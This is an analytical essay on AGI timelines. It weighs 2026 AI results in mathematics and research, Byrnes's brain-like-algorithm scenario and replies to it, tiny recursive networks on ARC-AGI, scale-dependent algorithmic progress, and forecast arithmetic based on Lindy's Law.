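In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, including work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, as TNW reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. The manuscripts therefore can't all be counted as established theorems. A Lean proof is strong evidence that a theorem is true, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended and decide whether the theorem matters.

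These results are evidence against the view that LLMs can only reproduce solutions from their training data, since nobody had published a solution to these problems. They also largely match Abram's picture of 2027 a year early, at least in mathematics. In 2025 he had complained that when he asked an LLM to prove a new theorem, the proof usually contained a basic error, often assuming the conclusion. Ruthenis's exception is also becoming relevant. He had said he wouldn't trust the rest of his forecast if mathematics were solved. It is still far from solved, but it has moved much further in that direction than he expected.

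These results are much weaker evidence against Tsvi, who had predicted a lack of new concepts, not a lack of proofs. In every case described above, a person could have stated the question before the model began. Castelvecchi wrote in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (*Nature*, 2026) that the systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature, including in some of the earlier Erdős solutions that Price found with Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* argues that AI combines existing ideas in new ways but has not developed conceptually new theories or structures. Its two authors are confident that AI eventually will.

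In *What Is Creativity?*, Aschieri distinguishes "analytic" intelligence, the ability to solve problems by analysing and modifying known concepts, from "synthetic" intelligence, the ability to create new concepts of general value. He thinks the leading models now have plenty of analytic intelligence, in some cases more than people do, but doubts whether they have synthetic intelligence.

Abram had warned about this kind of distinction, because people can keep redefining creativity as whatever AI hasn't done yet, and almost any discovery looks like a combination of old ideas afterwards. That worry is fair, but Tsvi stated his test in July 2025, before any of these results. The test was whether mathematicians would find many of AI's concepts as interesting as their own. None of these results passes it, but the value of new concepts can take years to become clear, so the test will tend to register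 success late.

Mathematics also suits current training methods unusually well, because a program can check a proof. A new concept is harder to reward, because no program can check in advance whether it will be fruitful. Ruthenis made this point when he doubted that faster work on conjectures would transform even mathematics. Erdős's list gives AI another advantage, because it contains many problems that few experts had tried. Finding the solvable ones among 1,179 is useful, but the number of solutions doesn't show how often a model succeeds on a problem that a researcher needs to solve.

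### Discoveries outside mathematics

Evidence from other fields is less favourable to AI. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* tested models on research projects in biology, chemistry, materials and physics. Each project required a model to propose hypotheses, design experiments or simulations, and interpret the results. The models did consistently worse than on ordinary science benchmarks, and larger models and longer reasoning brought diminishing returns. The leading models also shared many weaknesses, which suggests a common cause. But these models were from 2025, and newer models have often quickly surpassed results from that time.

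In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, in *The New York Times*, reports that a research group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, people had already chosen the subject and done some of the work. Ruthenis had made a similar point about an earlier case. He thought scientists who picked a problem because they knew it had an easy answer had done about 90% of the work. The dispute makes the announcement poor evidence of independent discovery, though Claude may still have contributed something.

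So his prediction about misleading reports fits the enzyme case fairly well and the Erdős problems badly. In mathematics, anyone can read the proof, and its validity doesn't depend on who suggested the problem. In biology, outsiders have to reconstruct who knew what and when, which is much harder if the model has read the researchers' unpublished notes.

AI research matters more for timelines than enzyme research does. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol turned out similarly.

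The agents didn't have to choose the questions, so even a success wouldn't have shown that they could. They failed at deciding what would count as a good answer to an open question, a task between solving a precise problem and forming a concept. Models also designed useless tests for METR, which suggests the same weakness. Two case studies can't establish a success rate, and authors may be hard to satisfy when they already have their own answer. But the questions were unpublished, so the agents probably hadn't seen the answers, and the judges knew the subject well.

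### How much research does AI lead?

AI companies have started to measure how much AI can be trusted to do. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the results depend partly on the models' judgment. But the rise is large enough that some of it is probably real.

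The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the research priorities, so a system can meet this definition without choosing its own problems. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

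How much AI speeds up research depends on how long the remaining work takes. Suppose AI did 26% of a company's research instantly and people did the rest as fast as before. The research would take 74% as long, so it would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Even if AI did 90%, research would go only ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth would take as long as before. If that tenth consists of choosing problems and judging results, people's attention would limit how fast research goes.

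AI also speeds up work that it doesn't lead. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI was making research engineering at AI companies about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026, around the time Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's work. METR's November estimate for Anthropic, on easily measured tasks, was about twice the previous year's pace. These figures measure different things, so they can't be combined into a trend. But both describe people working faster with AI, which *Numberwang* anticipated if LLMs could not complete the whole research cycle alone. In that case, one scientist might direct a handful of LLMs and work a few times as fast, but could not leave 1,000 of them to work on a problem unsupervised.

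Whether this is enough to produce a missing ingredient depends on the ingredient. Continual learning is a fairly well-posed problem, with tests and several partial methods. An AI that is good at solving posed problems could try thousands of variations on self-distillation and keep those that score best. Reasoning models came about in a similar way, when developers applied an old idea to LLMs. This evidence supports Abram's view that AI can help a great deal without much insight.

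AI would help far less if the missing ingredient were an idea nobody has had yet, because it would have no test to optimise against. Tsvi expects that several such ideas are missing, but he infers this mainly from how hard intelligence was for evolution to find, and he can't say what the ideas are. The 2026 results therefore shorten the expected wait for ingredients researchers can already describe, but the wait for the others remains about as uncertain as before.

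## Small systems built on a different algorithm

In June 2024 Jan Kulveit pointed out, in a comment on *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, that AGI could come sooner as well as later if LLMs lack an idea that people have to find for themselves. Smaller systems that have this "magic sauce", he wrote, might compete with LLMs, and very powerful AI could arrive before Aschenbrenner's trend lines predict.

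Forecasts such as Aschenbrenner's predict when developers will have enough effective compute to turn an LLM into AGI. A better algorithm might need so little compute that existing computers would be enough. The date would then depend on when somebody thinks of the algorithm. Another commenter on the same post thought AGI needed a second breakthrough as large as the transformer, but still expected it within about 1 to 15 years, partly because a single researcher could find it.

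A year later Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, developed this possibility in detail in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025). His main evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human brain, which also gives a rough idea of how much computing power the algorithm would need.

### The brain as a yardstick

In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how many operations a second a computer would need to match the brain. One of his methods counts the signals passing through synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. A computer might need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of one signal. Multiplying the low figures gives 10^13 operations a second, and multiplying the high ones gives 10^17. Carlsmith thought 10^15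 was probably enough, given the right software.

At 10^15 operations a second, a brain performs about 6 × 10^23 operations in its first 20 years (about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds). The table compares this with the estimated training compute of GPT-4 (2 × 10^25 operations) and of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI (5 × 10^26).

| Brain's operations a second | Total over 20 years | GPT-4's training compared with the brain | Grok 4's training compared with the brain |
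|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 6 × 10^21 | 3,000 times as much | 80,000 times as much |
| 10^15 | 6 × 10^23 | 30 times as much | 800 times as much |
| 10^17 | 6 × 10^25 | a third as much | 8 times as much |

One commenter on Byrnes's post put the price of 3 × 10^23 operations at about $200,000 in 2025 and expected it to fall to about $30,000 within five years. At the 2025 price, the middle estimate for a brain's worth of training, 6 × 10^23 operations, would cost about $400,000, which a small start-up could afford.

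However, the calculation leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. If developers had to repeat evolution's search, the computation in one childhood would hardly matter by comparison. Byrnes replies that the genome is too small to hold much knowledge, so evolution must mainly have supplied a compact learning algorithm. That is plausible, but a short algorithm can still take a very long time to find.

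The figure of 6 × 10^23 also leaves out the money and computing it would take to give an AI experience to learn from, for example by running robots or simulators. A child learns from 20 years of sights, sounds and conversations, many of which respond to what she does, and an AI would need something comparable.

The figure covers one successful run of a known algorithm, and the failed experiments needed to find that algorithm may cost even more. If researchers needed 1,000 full-length attempts to get it right, they would use 6 × 10^26 operations, slightly more than Grok 4's training, and pay about $400 million. A large AI company could afford that, but a few people in a basement could not, unless they could use short tests to identify the ideas worth pursuing.

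Researchers also disagree about how to use the brain as a guide. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes treats the brain's computation as an upper bound. He notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, claims AGI needs ridiculously little compute, while a forecast on Metaculus says it needs orders of magnitude more than Byrnes thinks. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* objected that counting operations is misleading because the brain also moves data among its connections much faster than a single chip can. The reader's figure of 5,000 chips came from OpenAI's o3 and nobody had checked it, but moving data does limit many AI systems.

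All this is a reason not to rule out AGI on modest hardware. It does very little to help predict when AGI will arrive, because computing on this scale has been available for years. In 2020, OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about half as many operations as a human brain performs in 20 years, and nobody has yet worked out how to use that amount to produce an adult mind.

### Byrnes's scenario

Byrnes counts a system as AGI only if it could write a business plan, found a company and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. This is a higher standard than doing most cognitive work as well as most humans. He believes LLMs will never meet his standard, whatever developers add to them, though he says he could be wrong. He says they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

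Byrnes's argument starts from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and Byrnes considers it a single learning algorithm that starts out almost random. People with the same brain design learned to farm, do science and build rockets, although evolution had selected for none of these. So he thinks one AGI design could likewise learn industrial design or how to control an unfamiliar robot without a special version for the job. There are dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but they contradict one another, and no simulation based on them does anything close to what the cortex does.

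Byrnes presents his numbers as guesses.

| Quantity | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Hardware to train and run a human-level system | About one gaming graphics card |
| Training compute | A thousandth of what the largest LLMs used in 2022 |
| Research needed to get from clear promise to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Time from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence | 0 to 2 years |
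| Time until this happens | Probably 5 to 25 years |

Byrnes uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. His training compute figure implies about 2 × 10^22 operations, since he uses GPT-4 as the example from 2022. Spread over 20 years, that is 3 × 10^13 operations a second, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. If the brain needs 10^15, his estimate is about 30 times too low. That would change who could afford to build the system but hardly change the date, because thousands of organisations can pay half a million dollars.

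His most unusual claim is that so little research separates the first promising system from superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, crossing this gap takes millions of person-years of research. Byrnes thinks LLMs became useful early because they copy human text, which gives them a lot of ability long before they have everything they need. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It would look useless next to an LLM until nearly all its parts worked. Once they did, developers could give it more neurons, run it faster and copy it.

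Byrnes therefore expects almost no warning. This also makes his scenario hard to test, because until its last two years we would see some obscure research with unimpressive results whether he is right or wrong. The lack of visible progress on brain-like AI is thus weak evidence in either direction.

His view of LLMs is easier to check. In 2025 he expected them to remain a "mundane productivity enhancer" for researchers, like code editors and search engines. That prediction is hard to reconcile with the speed-up METR found at Anthropic and with the solutions to Erdős's problems. But none of the models involved chose and ran an ambitious project without people, so these results don't refute his stricter claim.

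### Would there be warning?

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the longest reply to Byrnes, accepts that a new kind of AI might replace LLMs but expects it to arrive more gradually than Byrnes does. He argues that a weak version of an algorithm usually comes before a good one, and that researchers would first get the new algorithm to work by using a lot of compute. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a large cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

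An algorithm with a simple core could still take years to develop. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern LLMs work, yet the field took years to reach them. Even Go programs took many years to move through the range of human skill. He estimates that each tenfold increase in AlphaZero's compute improved its play by 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill, so going from a skilled amateur to far beyond the best human took about 30 to 300 times more compute. For AI that matches top experts, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, an improvement of 5.5 standard deviations, as in his Go example, would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute.

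Another commenter argued that the brain's algorithm must consist of parts that were each useful when they appeared, because evolution keeps a change only if it helps immediately. If there are 20 such parts, the commenter said, a few might be enough for an early AGI, and finding the rest could take a lot of work. Byrnes answered that an incomplete set would do nothing LLMs can't already do, so nobody would be impressed until the set was almost complete. A third commenter supported him with the example of a steam engine. Engineers developed it from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

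Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagree about whether developers could combine the new algorithm with an LLM. Greenblatt sees no reason why a brain-like system couldn't also learn from a huge amount of human text, which would make its early versions useful and its progress visible. Byrnes thinks copying what people say would interfere with the system's learning, because someone who hears a remark she doesn't understand learns more by asking what it means than by automatically repeating it.

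Greenblatt's argument is stronger. Developers have strong commercial reasons to add a promising method to a product that already works, as they did with reasoning training for LLMs. Byrnes's example shows that a person wouldn't benefit from reflexive copying, but an AI could learn from text first and ask questions later.

In a further comment, Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 high-end chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. Byrnes allows up to two years, so the 3% applies to a more extreme version of his scenario. Greenblatt gave about a 10% chance to a less dramatic event, in which a sudden advance worth at least two years of AI progress happens before AI can fully automate AI research. The 10% estimate is more relevant to Kulveit's point about timelines, because an advance of that size would put AI ahead of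 the trend even if it happened in a large data centre.

Greenblatt's gradual version can still be fast. If somebody found the new algorithm, it could run in the data centres that companies have already built for LLMs, without the years of construction that LLMs required.

### Tiny networks that beat LLMs at puzzles

In 2025, two very small neural networks did better than many LLMs on ARC-AGI. They are the closest thing to an experimental test of Kulveit's idea. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced HRM, a network with 27 million parameters. HRM solved 40.3% of ARC-AGI-1, according to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026). A year earlier, o1-preview had solved 18% of a different set of the puzzles.

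HRM reasons in its internal state, which it updates repeatedly before answering, whereas an LLM reasons by writing out text. It has two modules that update at different speeds, inspired by the way different parts of the brain do. The fast module handles details, and the slow one guides it.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, found that most of this design was unnecessary. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has one network with two layers and 7 million parameters. It keeps the puzzle x, its current answer y and some working notes z, all as lists of numbers, and repeats two operations:

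z ← f(x, y, z), several times

y ← f(y, z)

The first operation improves the notes using the puzzle and the current answer. The second uses the notes to improve the answer. The model repeats both operations for up to 16 steps, and during training it receives a correction after each step. If its first attempt at a sudoku has 20 wrong cells, it can fix some of them on the next step and use the corrected cells to work out others.

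TRM relies on repetition instead of size. With the settings listed in *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026), each improvement step has three cycles, and each cycle updates the notes four times and the answer once. Over 16 steps, the puzzle goes through the two-layer network 240 times, which amounts to 480 layers of processing. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that this was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and most other LLMs, with less than 0.01% of their parameters. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the TRM paper won first place in the ARC Prize's 2025 paper award.

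ARC Prize examined HRM in August 2025 and concluded that repeatedly refining the answer, especially during training, contributed a lot to its gains, while its two-speed design contributed little. TRM's better score with a single network supports this. So does *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), which compared five designs on grid puzzles. HRM and two other networks that loop over their own output steadily corrected their answers over 16 steps, while a plain transformer and an older type of network didn't improve and still had more than 30 cells wrong at the end.

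HRM therefore worked because of its loop, not its brain-inspired design. Reasoning models also have a loop, since they process the text they have already written as they continue. The small networks show that the loop doesn't need language, which may greatly reduce the compute it requires, but that is a modest change compared with the new learning algorithm Byrnes has in mind.

Their training was also extremely narrow. The networks learned from about 1,000 examples, but less efficiently than that number suggests. HRM and TRM both trained for 100,000 epochs, or passes through the data, so they may have seen altered versions of the puzzles some 100 million times in all. They also learn a separate code for each puzzle, and have to train on a puzzle's worked examples before they can attempt it. ARC Prize found that HRM benefited little from practice on other puzzles. TRM needs a new training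 run even to move from ARC to sudoku, whereas a person can go from one of these puzzles straight to a crossword.

Specialised programs have always outperformed LLMs on narrow tasks. Nobody took Fast Downward's success at Blocksworld as a sign that conventional planners would become AGI. HRM and TRM are somewhat better evidence because they learned their skill from examples. Their importance for a forecast depends on whether the method keeps its advantage as tasks become more varied, and the early signs are poor. TRM scored 45% on the first version of ARC-AGI but only 8% on the second, where the best LLMs now score above 95%. Later work has made the networks even smaller, including a successor with 2 million parameters, but has not made them general.

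### Gains that grow with scale

Byrnes expects people to find the new algorithm by experimenting with toy models. That works only if a good algorithm looks good even in a small model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this was true of LLMs and found that the most important improvements became more valuable as models grew.

The clearest example is the transformer itself, which replaced an older design called the LSTM from 2017 onwards. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at various sizes and measured the transformer's compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more compute the LSTM needed to predict text equally well. The gain was 7.9 at a low standard of accuracy and 29 at a higher one. They extrapolated it to about 77 at the largest training runs of 2017. (Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*,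 a summary by a research group, gives 91.)

Developers made another large gain in 2022, when they corrected the rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Forethought reports that the correction made almost no difference in training runs of about 10^20 operations but gave a gain of a factor of ten or more in the largest ones. Most of the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave small gains that did not change with scale. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts their combined gain at less than a factor of ten.

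Much of the past decade's algorithmic progress depended on larger training runs. From 2017 to 2025, better algorithms made training at the frontier about 21,400 times as efficient. If developers had never trained a model with more than 10^18 operations, the same algorithms would have made training only 155 times as efficient. Efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7, and almost all of the gain would have come from the switch to transformers. A small team that kept its computers from 2017 would therefore have missed most of the benefit of the field's research.

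That is a good argument against someone building AGI in a basement. If the missing ingredient behaves like the transformer, a company with a large data centre will get far more out of it than a researcher with a gaming graphics card, and may be the only one to reach AGI with it. The ingredient might even require larger models than today's. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, speculates that brains generalise well because they are enormous networks that learn quickly from little data. He proposes testing this by training models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, and expects them to perform badly until near the end of training. He rates the idea "unlikely", but if he were right, small experiments would wrongly suggest that it failed.

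The same results are a weaker argument against a small team making the discovery. According to Forethought, the transformer was already about six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations. A modern data-centre chip can perform that many in a few seconds. At 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, one chip takes about three days to perform 10^20, and a hundred chips could perform 10^22 in the same time. A start-up today can therefore run experiments that would have revealed both of the large gains. We don't know whether the next large gain will also show up at that scale or only in training runs that cost a billion dollars.

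Byrnes uses the same paper to support his own view. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), he estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since the transformer total roughly a factor of ten from 2018 to 2026. If so, researchers got close to the limit soon after they had the right idea, and he expects the same to happen with the next one. This is his response to Greenblatt, who predicts slow progress from an inefficient version to an efficient one.

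Byrnes tested the estimate on nanochat, a small model that cost $73 to train and matches GPT-2, which cost about 600 times as much in 2019 (about $43,000). He suggests that the drop could consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient software and 8 from better data. He chose these factors to show that his account was possible, so they don't confirm it.

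However, two points suggest that LLMs kept improving long after the core idea was in place. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing model's abilities falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, the first version of Byrnes's post, also objected that he should have counted reasoning training as an efficiency gain, since it lets a small model do things that a much larger model without it cannot. Byrnes would attribute much of this improvement to better data, including text written by larger models, and he doesn't expect a brain-like system to depend on data in that way.

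One successful design is a very small sample. These studies measure improvements at predicting text, so we can't infer from them how an algorithm that learns differently would behave. Byrnes himself says the history of LLMs isn't strong evidence for his side.

### If LLMs find the algorithm

LLMs could also find the better algorithm themselves, as a commenter on *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* expected. Even a model too clumsy and expensive for most jobs might be good enough to find it. The date of AGI would then still depend on how fast LLMs improve, which would determine when the search began. A real gap in LLMs' abilities might delay AGI by only a year or two in that case.

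Byrnes expects LLMs to play only a supporting part in discovering the new algorithm. He adds that it wouldn't matter much to him if they did more, because the dangerous period begins once the algorithm exists, whoever finds it. But it would matter a great deal for timelines, because a search by LLMs would speed up with every improvement in the models and every new data centre, while a search by people depends on how often a few researchers have the right idea.

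LLMs are much better suited to finding some algorithms than others. They could do well at finding a replacement for the transformer, because anyone can train two small models with the same compute and see which predicts text better. The results of Gundlach and colleagues imply that LLMs should test each candidate at several sizes and look for a gain that grows with size. Forethought points out that such gains become easier to notice as compute increases. If nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would stand out today, because it might still be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one.

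A brain-like learner offers no such test if Byrnes is right that its early versions do nothing impressive, because changing one part of a system that doesn't work usually produces another that doesn't work. LLMs might still help by reading the neuroscience literature. Byrnes expects that once people understand the brain's algorithm in outline, some 100,000 papers on its details will help them fill in the rest. LLMs could already extract what matters from those papers much faster than people can, which would shorten the last part of the search more than the first.

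### The companies betting against LLMs

Several well-known researchers have left large AI companies to look for an alternative. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* says most of them are pursuing either world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change, or reinforcement learning without human data. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs to build world models, while Sutton's Oak Lab is pursuing reinforcement learning.

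LeCun's design is called JEPA, for joint embedding predictive architecture. An LLM predicts the exact next token, and a video generator predicts pixels. JEPA first compresses its input into an abstract description and then predicts the next description, so it can ignore details that don't matter. For example, to predict what happens when someone pushes a cup off a table, it has to represent that the cup falls, but not the pattern on the cup. LeCun wants to combine JEPA with a second system that acts, learns from the consequences and uses JEPA's predictions to compare plans before trying them. At Meta, a version called V-JEPA 2 enabled a robot to move unfamiliar objects when told to. For now, this kind of planning works only on fairly short, specific tasks.

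Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, describes the years from 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and says the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He thinks more scaling of the same method won't be enough, but unlike Byrnes, he still expects to need a lot of computing.

These companies make a breakthrough somewhat more likely, because they pay skilled people to try ideas that LLM developers might neglect. Their existence is weaker evidence that LLMs are a dead end, since founders raising money for an alternative have an incentive to say so. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, and describes the case against scaling as largely a hunch.

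So far the alternatives don't learn as efficiently as people do. The Transformer article's writer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a driving test in Florida, or perhaps 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. The system that drives Waymo's robotaxis isn't an LLM and learns from experience, but it has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, about 130,000 times as many, and billions more in simulation. The comparison overstates how efficiently the writer learned, because she had already spent her childhood learning how objects and people move. A world model is supposed to provide that background, so a good test of LeCun's approach would be whether a system with one can learn to drive in a few thousand miles.

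If world models turn out to be what LLMs lack, a start-up may not be the first to use them in an AGI. Google DeepMind announced at the start of 2025 that it would build very large models that simulate the world, and it already has the data centres to train them and LLMs to combine them with.

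## What a missing ingredient does to a forecast

Nobody knows when, or whether, one of these companies will find what LLMs lack. A forecaster who thinks AGI depends on that discovery still has to estimate its probability for each year. Scott Alexander proposed a rough way to do this in Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. He accepted, for the sake of argument, that AGI needs a new paradigm, and disputed only that this means AGI must be far away.

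### Alexander's rule

Alexander used Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. Here it applies to the wait for the next breakthrough. If the last breakthrough as large as the one AGI needs came a years ago, the chance of another within t years is

t ÷ (a + t)

The formula assumes that today is a random moment in the wait. That gives a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter of it, with at most a third as much time left as has already passed. The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote, so another advance of that size has a 25% chance of arriving within three years. Modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, was 16 years old, so an advance of that size has a 25% chance of arriving within a little over five years. People who expect LLMs to reach AGI think it will happen about that soon.

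But the formula also has a very long tail. With a = 9, the chance reaches 50% after nine years, 75% after 27 and 90% only after 81.

The result depends heavily on a. Alexander chose 9 and 16 by asking how much AGI would have in common with LLMs. He expects AGI to use neural networks, because the brain is a neural network, and probably deep learning too. He reads LeCun as rejecting LLMs but not deep learning, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as wanting to combine deep learning with something else. If AGI needed an advance only as large as reasoning training (2024), a would be 2 and the 25% point would come in eight months. If it needed one as large as the multi-layer perceptron (1967), a would be 59 and the 25% point would be 20 years away.

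Alexander's own list of landmarks allows a small test of the rule. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, the rule would have given a 50% chance of a comparable advance by 1985 and a 79% chance by 2010, when deep learning arrived. The wait was long but not implausibly so, though a handful of landmarks picked in hindsight can't show that the rule is accurate.

A more serious problem is that the rule estimates when a breakthrough of a certain size will come, but AGI may need a particular breakthrough. Sceptics would say that the transformer was a huge advance but did not lead towards AGI. If only half of advances that size supplied the missing ingredient, the 25% chance in three years would fall to about 12%. If AGI needed two separate advances, as Tsvi thinks likely, and researchers looked for both at once, the chance of having both would be 6% in three years and 28% in ten,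 even with a = 9.

Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than the rule implies because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast. If search effort doubled every three years, the next three years would contain slightly more research than the previous nine, and counting effort instead of years would raise the 25% to 53%. But Alexander also argues that companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs keep improving. If he is right, most of the new researchers are working on LLMs, and the search has grown much less than the field. In the replies on Astral Codex Ten, one reader doubted that companies were neglecting the search and asked what else Sutskever's company could be doing.

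*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* makes a broader objection to forecasts of this kind. It argues that forecasters who assume researchers will solve the known sub-problems on schedule, such as getting models to learn from video as LLMs learn from text, might as well pick any year they like for AGI itself. This is a fair complaint about forecasts that leave such problems out, but Alexander's rule assigns a probability to a discovery instead of assuming a date for it. Someone who declines to use any such probability still can't conclude that AGI is far away.

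### Would existing computers save time?

Turning a breakthrough into AGI would take time. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and if the next advance took as long to develop, most of the probability of AGI arriving early would disappear. Alexander replies that developers spent most of those five years scaling up, which they would not have to do again. A company that found a new method in 2030 could quickly put enough compute behind it to train a network the size of a human brain.

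Scaling accounts for only part of the five years, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 and needed two more years to turn a model like it into ChatGPT. Part of that time went into teaching models to follow instructions, and an unfamiliar kind of AI would probably need similar work. More compute also can't speed up learning that depends on events in the real world, such as whether a business succeeds.

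The first version might not be useful either. One of Alexander's readers imagined an agent that learns on the job but has to be shown a task 500 to 1,000 times, where a person needs five or ten demonstrations. Few employers would bother training it.

A two-year lag between the breakthrough and AGI lowers short-term forecasts much more than long-term ones. With a = 9, it cuts the chance of AGI within three years from 25% to 10%, because the breakthrough would have to come in the first year. The chance within ten years falls only from 53% to 47%. Alexander's claim about existing compute is plausible for a replacement that trains on the same data and chips as the transformer, but much less plausible for a system that has to gather its own experience.

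### Combining the two routes

Some invented numbers show how a possible gap changes a forecast. Suppose that if scaling is enough for AGI, it succeeds within t years with probability S = t² ÷ (t² + 16), which gives a median of four years. Suppose also that a breakthrough could deliver AGI without delay, whether or not scaling is enough, with probability B = t ÷ (a + t). A forecaster who gives "scaling suffices" a 50% chance, and treats the two routes as independent, gets

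chance of AGI within t years = B + 0.5 × S × (1 − B)

The first term is the chance that a breakthrough arrives. The second is the chance that none does but scaling is enough and has succeeded by then. At three years with a = 9, the sum is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.36 × 0.75, or about 39%.

| Does scaling suffice? | Breakthroughs | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly | Ignored | 36% | 61% | 86% |
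| 50% chance | Ignored | 18% | 30% | 43% |
| 50% chance | a = 9 | 39% | 55% | 73% |
| 50% chance | a = 16 | 31% | 47% | 65% |
| Certainly | a = 9 | 52% | 75% | 93% |
| Certainly | a = 16 | 46% | 70% | 92% |

The first row is the pure trend forecast. Allowing for a gap and for breakthroughs always makes a late arrival more likely than in that forecast. The chance that AGI takes more than ten years rises from 14% to 27% with a = 9 and to 35% with a = 16.

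The effect on early arrival depends on how soon a breakthrough can come. With these formulas, the combined forecast is ahead of the trend only for the first 32 ÷ a years, which is about three and a half years for a = 9 and two years for a = 16. If the breakthrough were as rare as the multi-layer perceptron, the lead would end after about six months. Some of this lead comes from the shapes of the curves, since the trend curve starts almost flat while Alexander's rule gives a breakthrough a fair chance from the first day.

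The early gain comes entirely from including possible breakthroughs in the forecast. A forecaster who is certain that scaling suffices can include them too, and then gets a 52% chance of AGI within three years with a = 9, compared with 39% for someone who thinks there may be a gap. When both forecasts include breakthroughs, the possibility of a gap makes AGI less likely at every date and for either value of a. Kulveit's comment that a smaller system could overtake the trend is therefore a good reason to include a second route to AGI in a forecast, but a gap in LLMs does not itself bring AGI nearer.

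The two routes may not be independent. If LLMs already have everything AGI needs, there may be no breakthrough that would get there sooner. Counting breakthroughs only in cases where LLMs lack something lowers the three-year figure for a = 9 from 39% to about 30%, below the trend's 36%. But a company that sees scaling fail will assign more people to look for new ideas. Alexander expects a few months of confusion while companies try ideas they already have, after which "scaling will continue from wherever it left off". That happened with reasoning training, but his expectation assumes that somebody has already had the right idea.

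The median changes much less than the later part of the distribution. With a = 9, the median rises only from 4 years to 4.2, while the time by which AGI has a 90% chance of arriving rises from 12 years to about 37. With a = 16, the median is 5.5 years and the 90% point is about 64 years. For a similar reason, one commenter on *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* thought that a possible gap should lengthen expected timelines without ruling out very short ones, and that people should look at the whole distribution.

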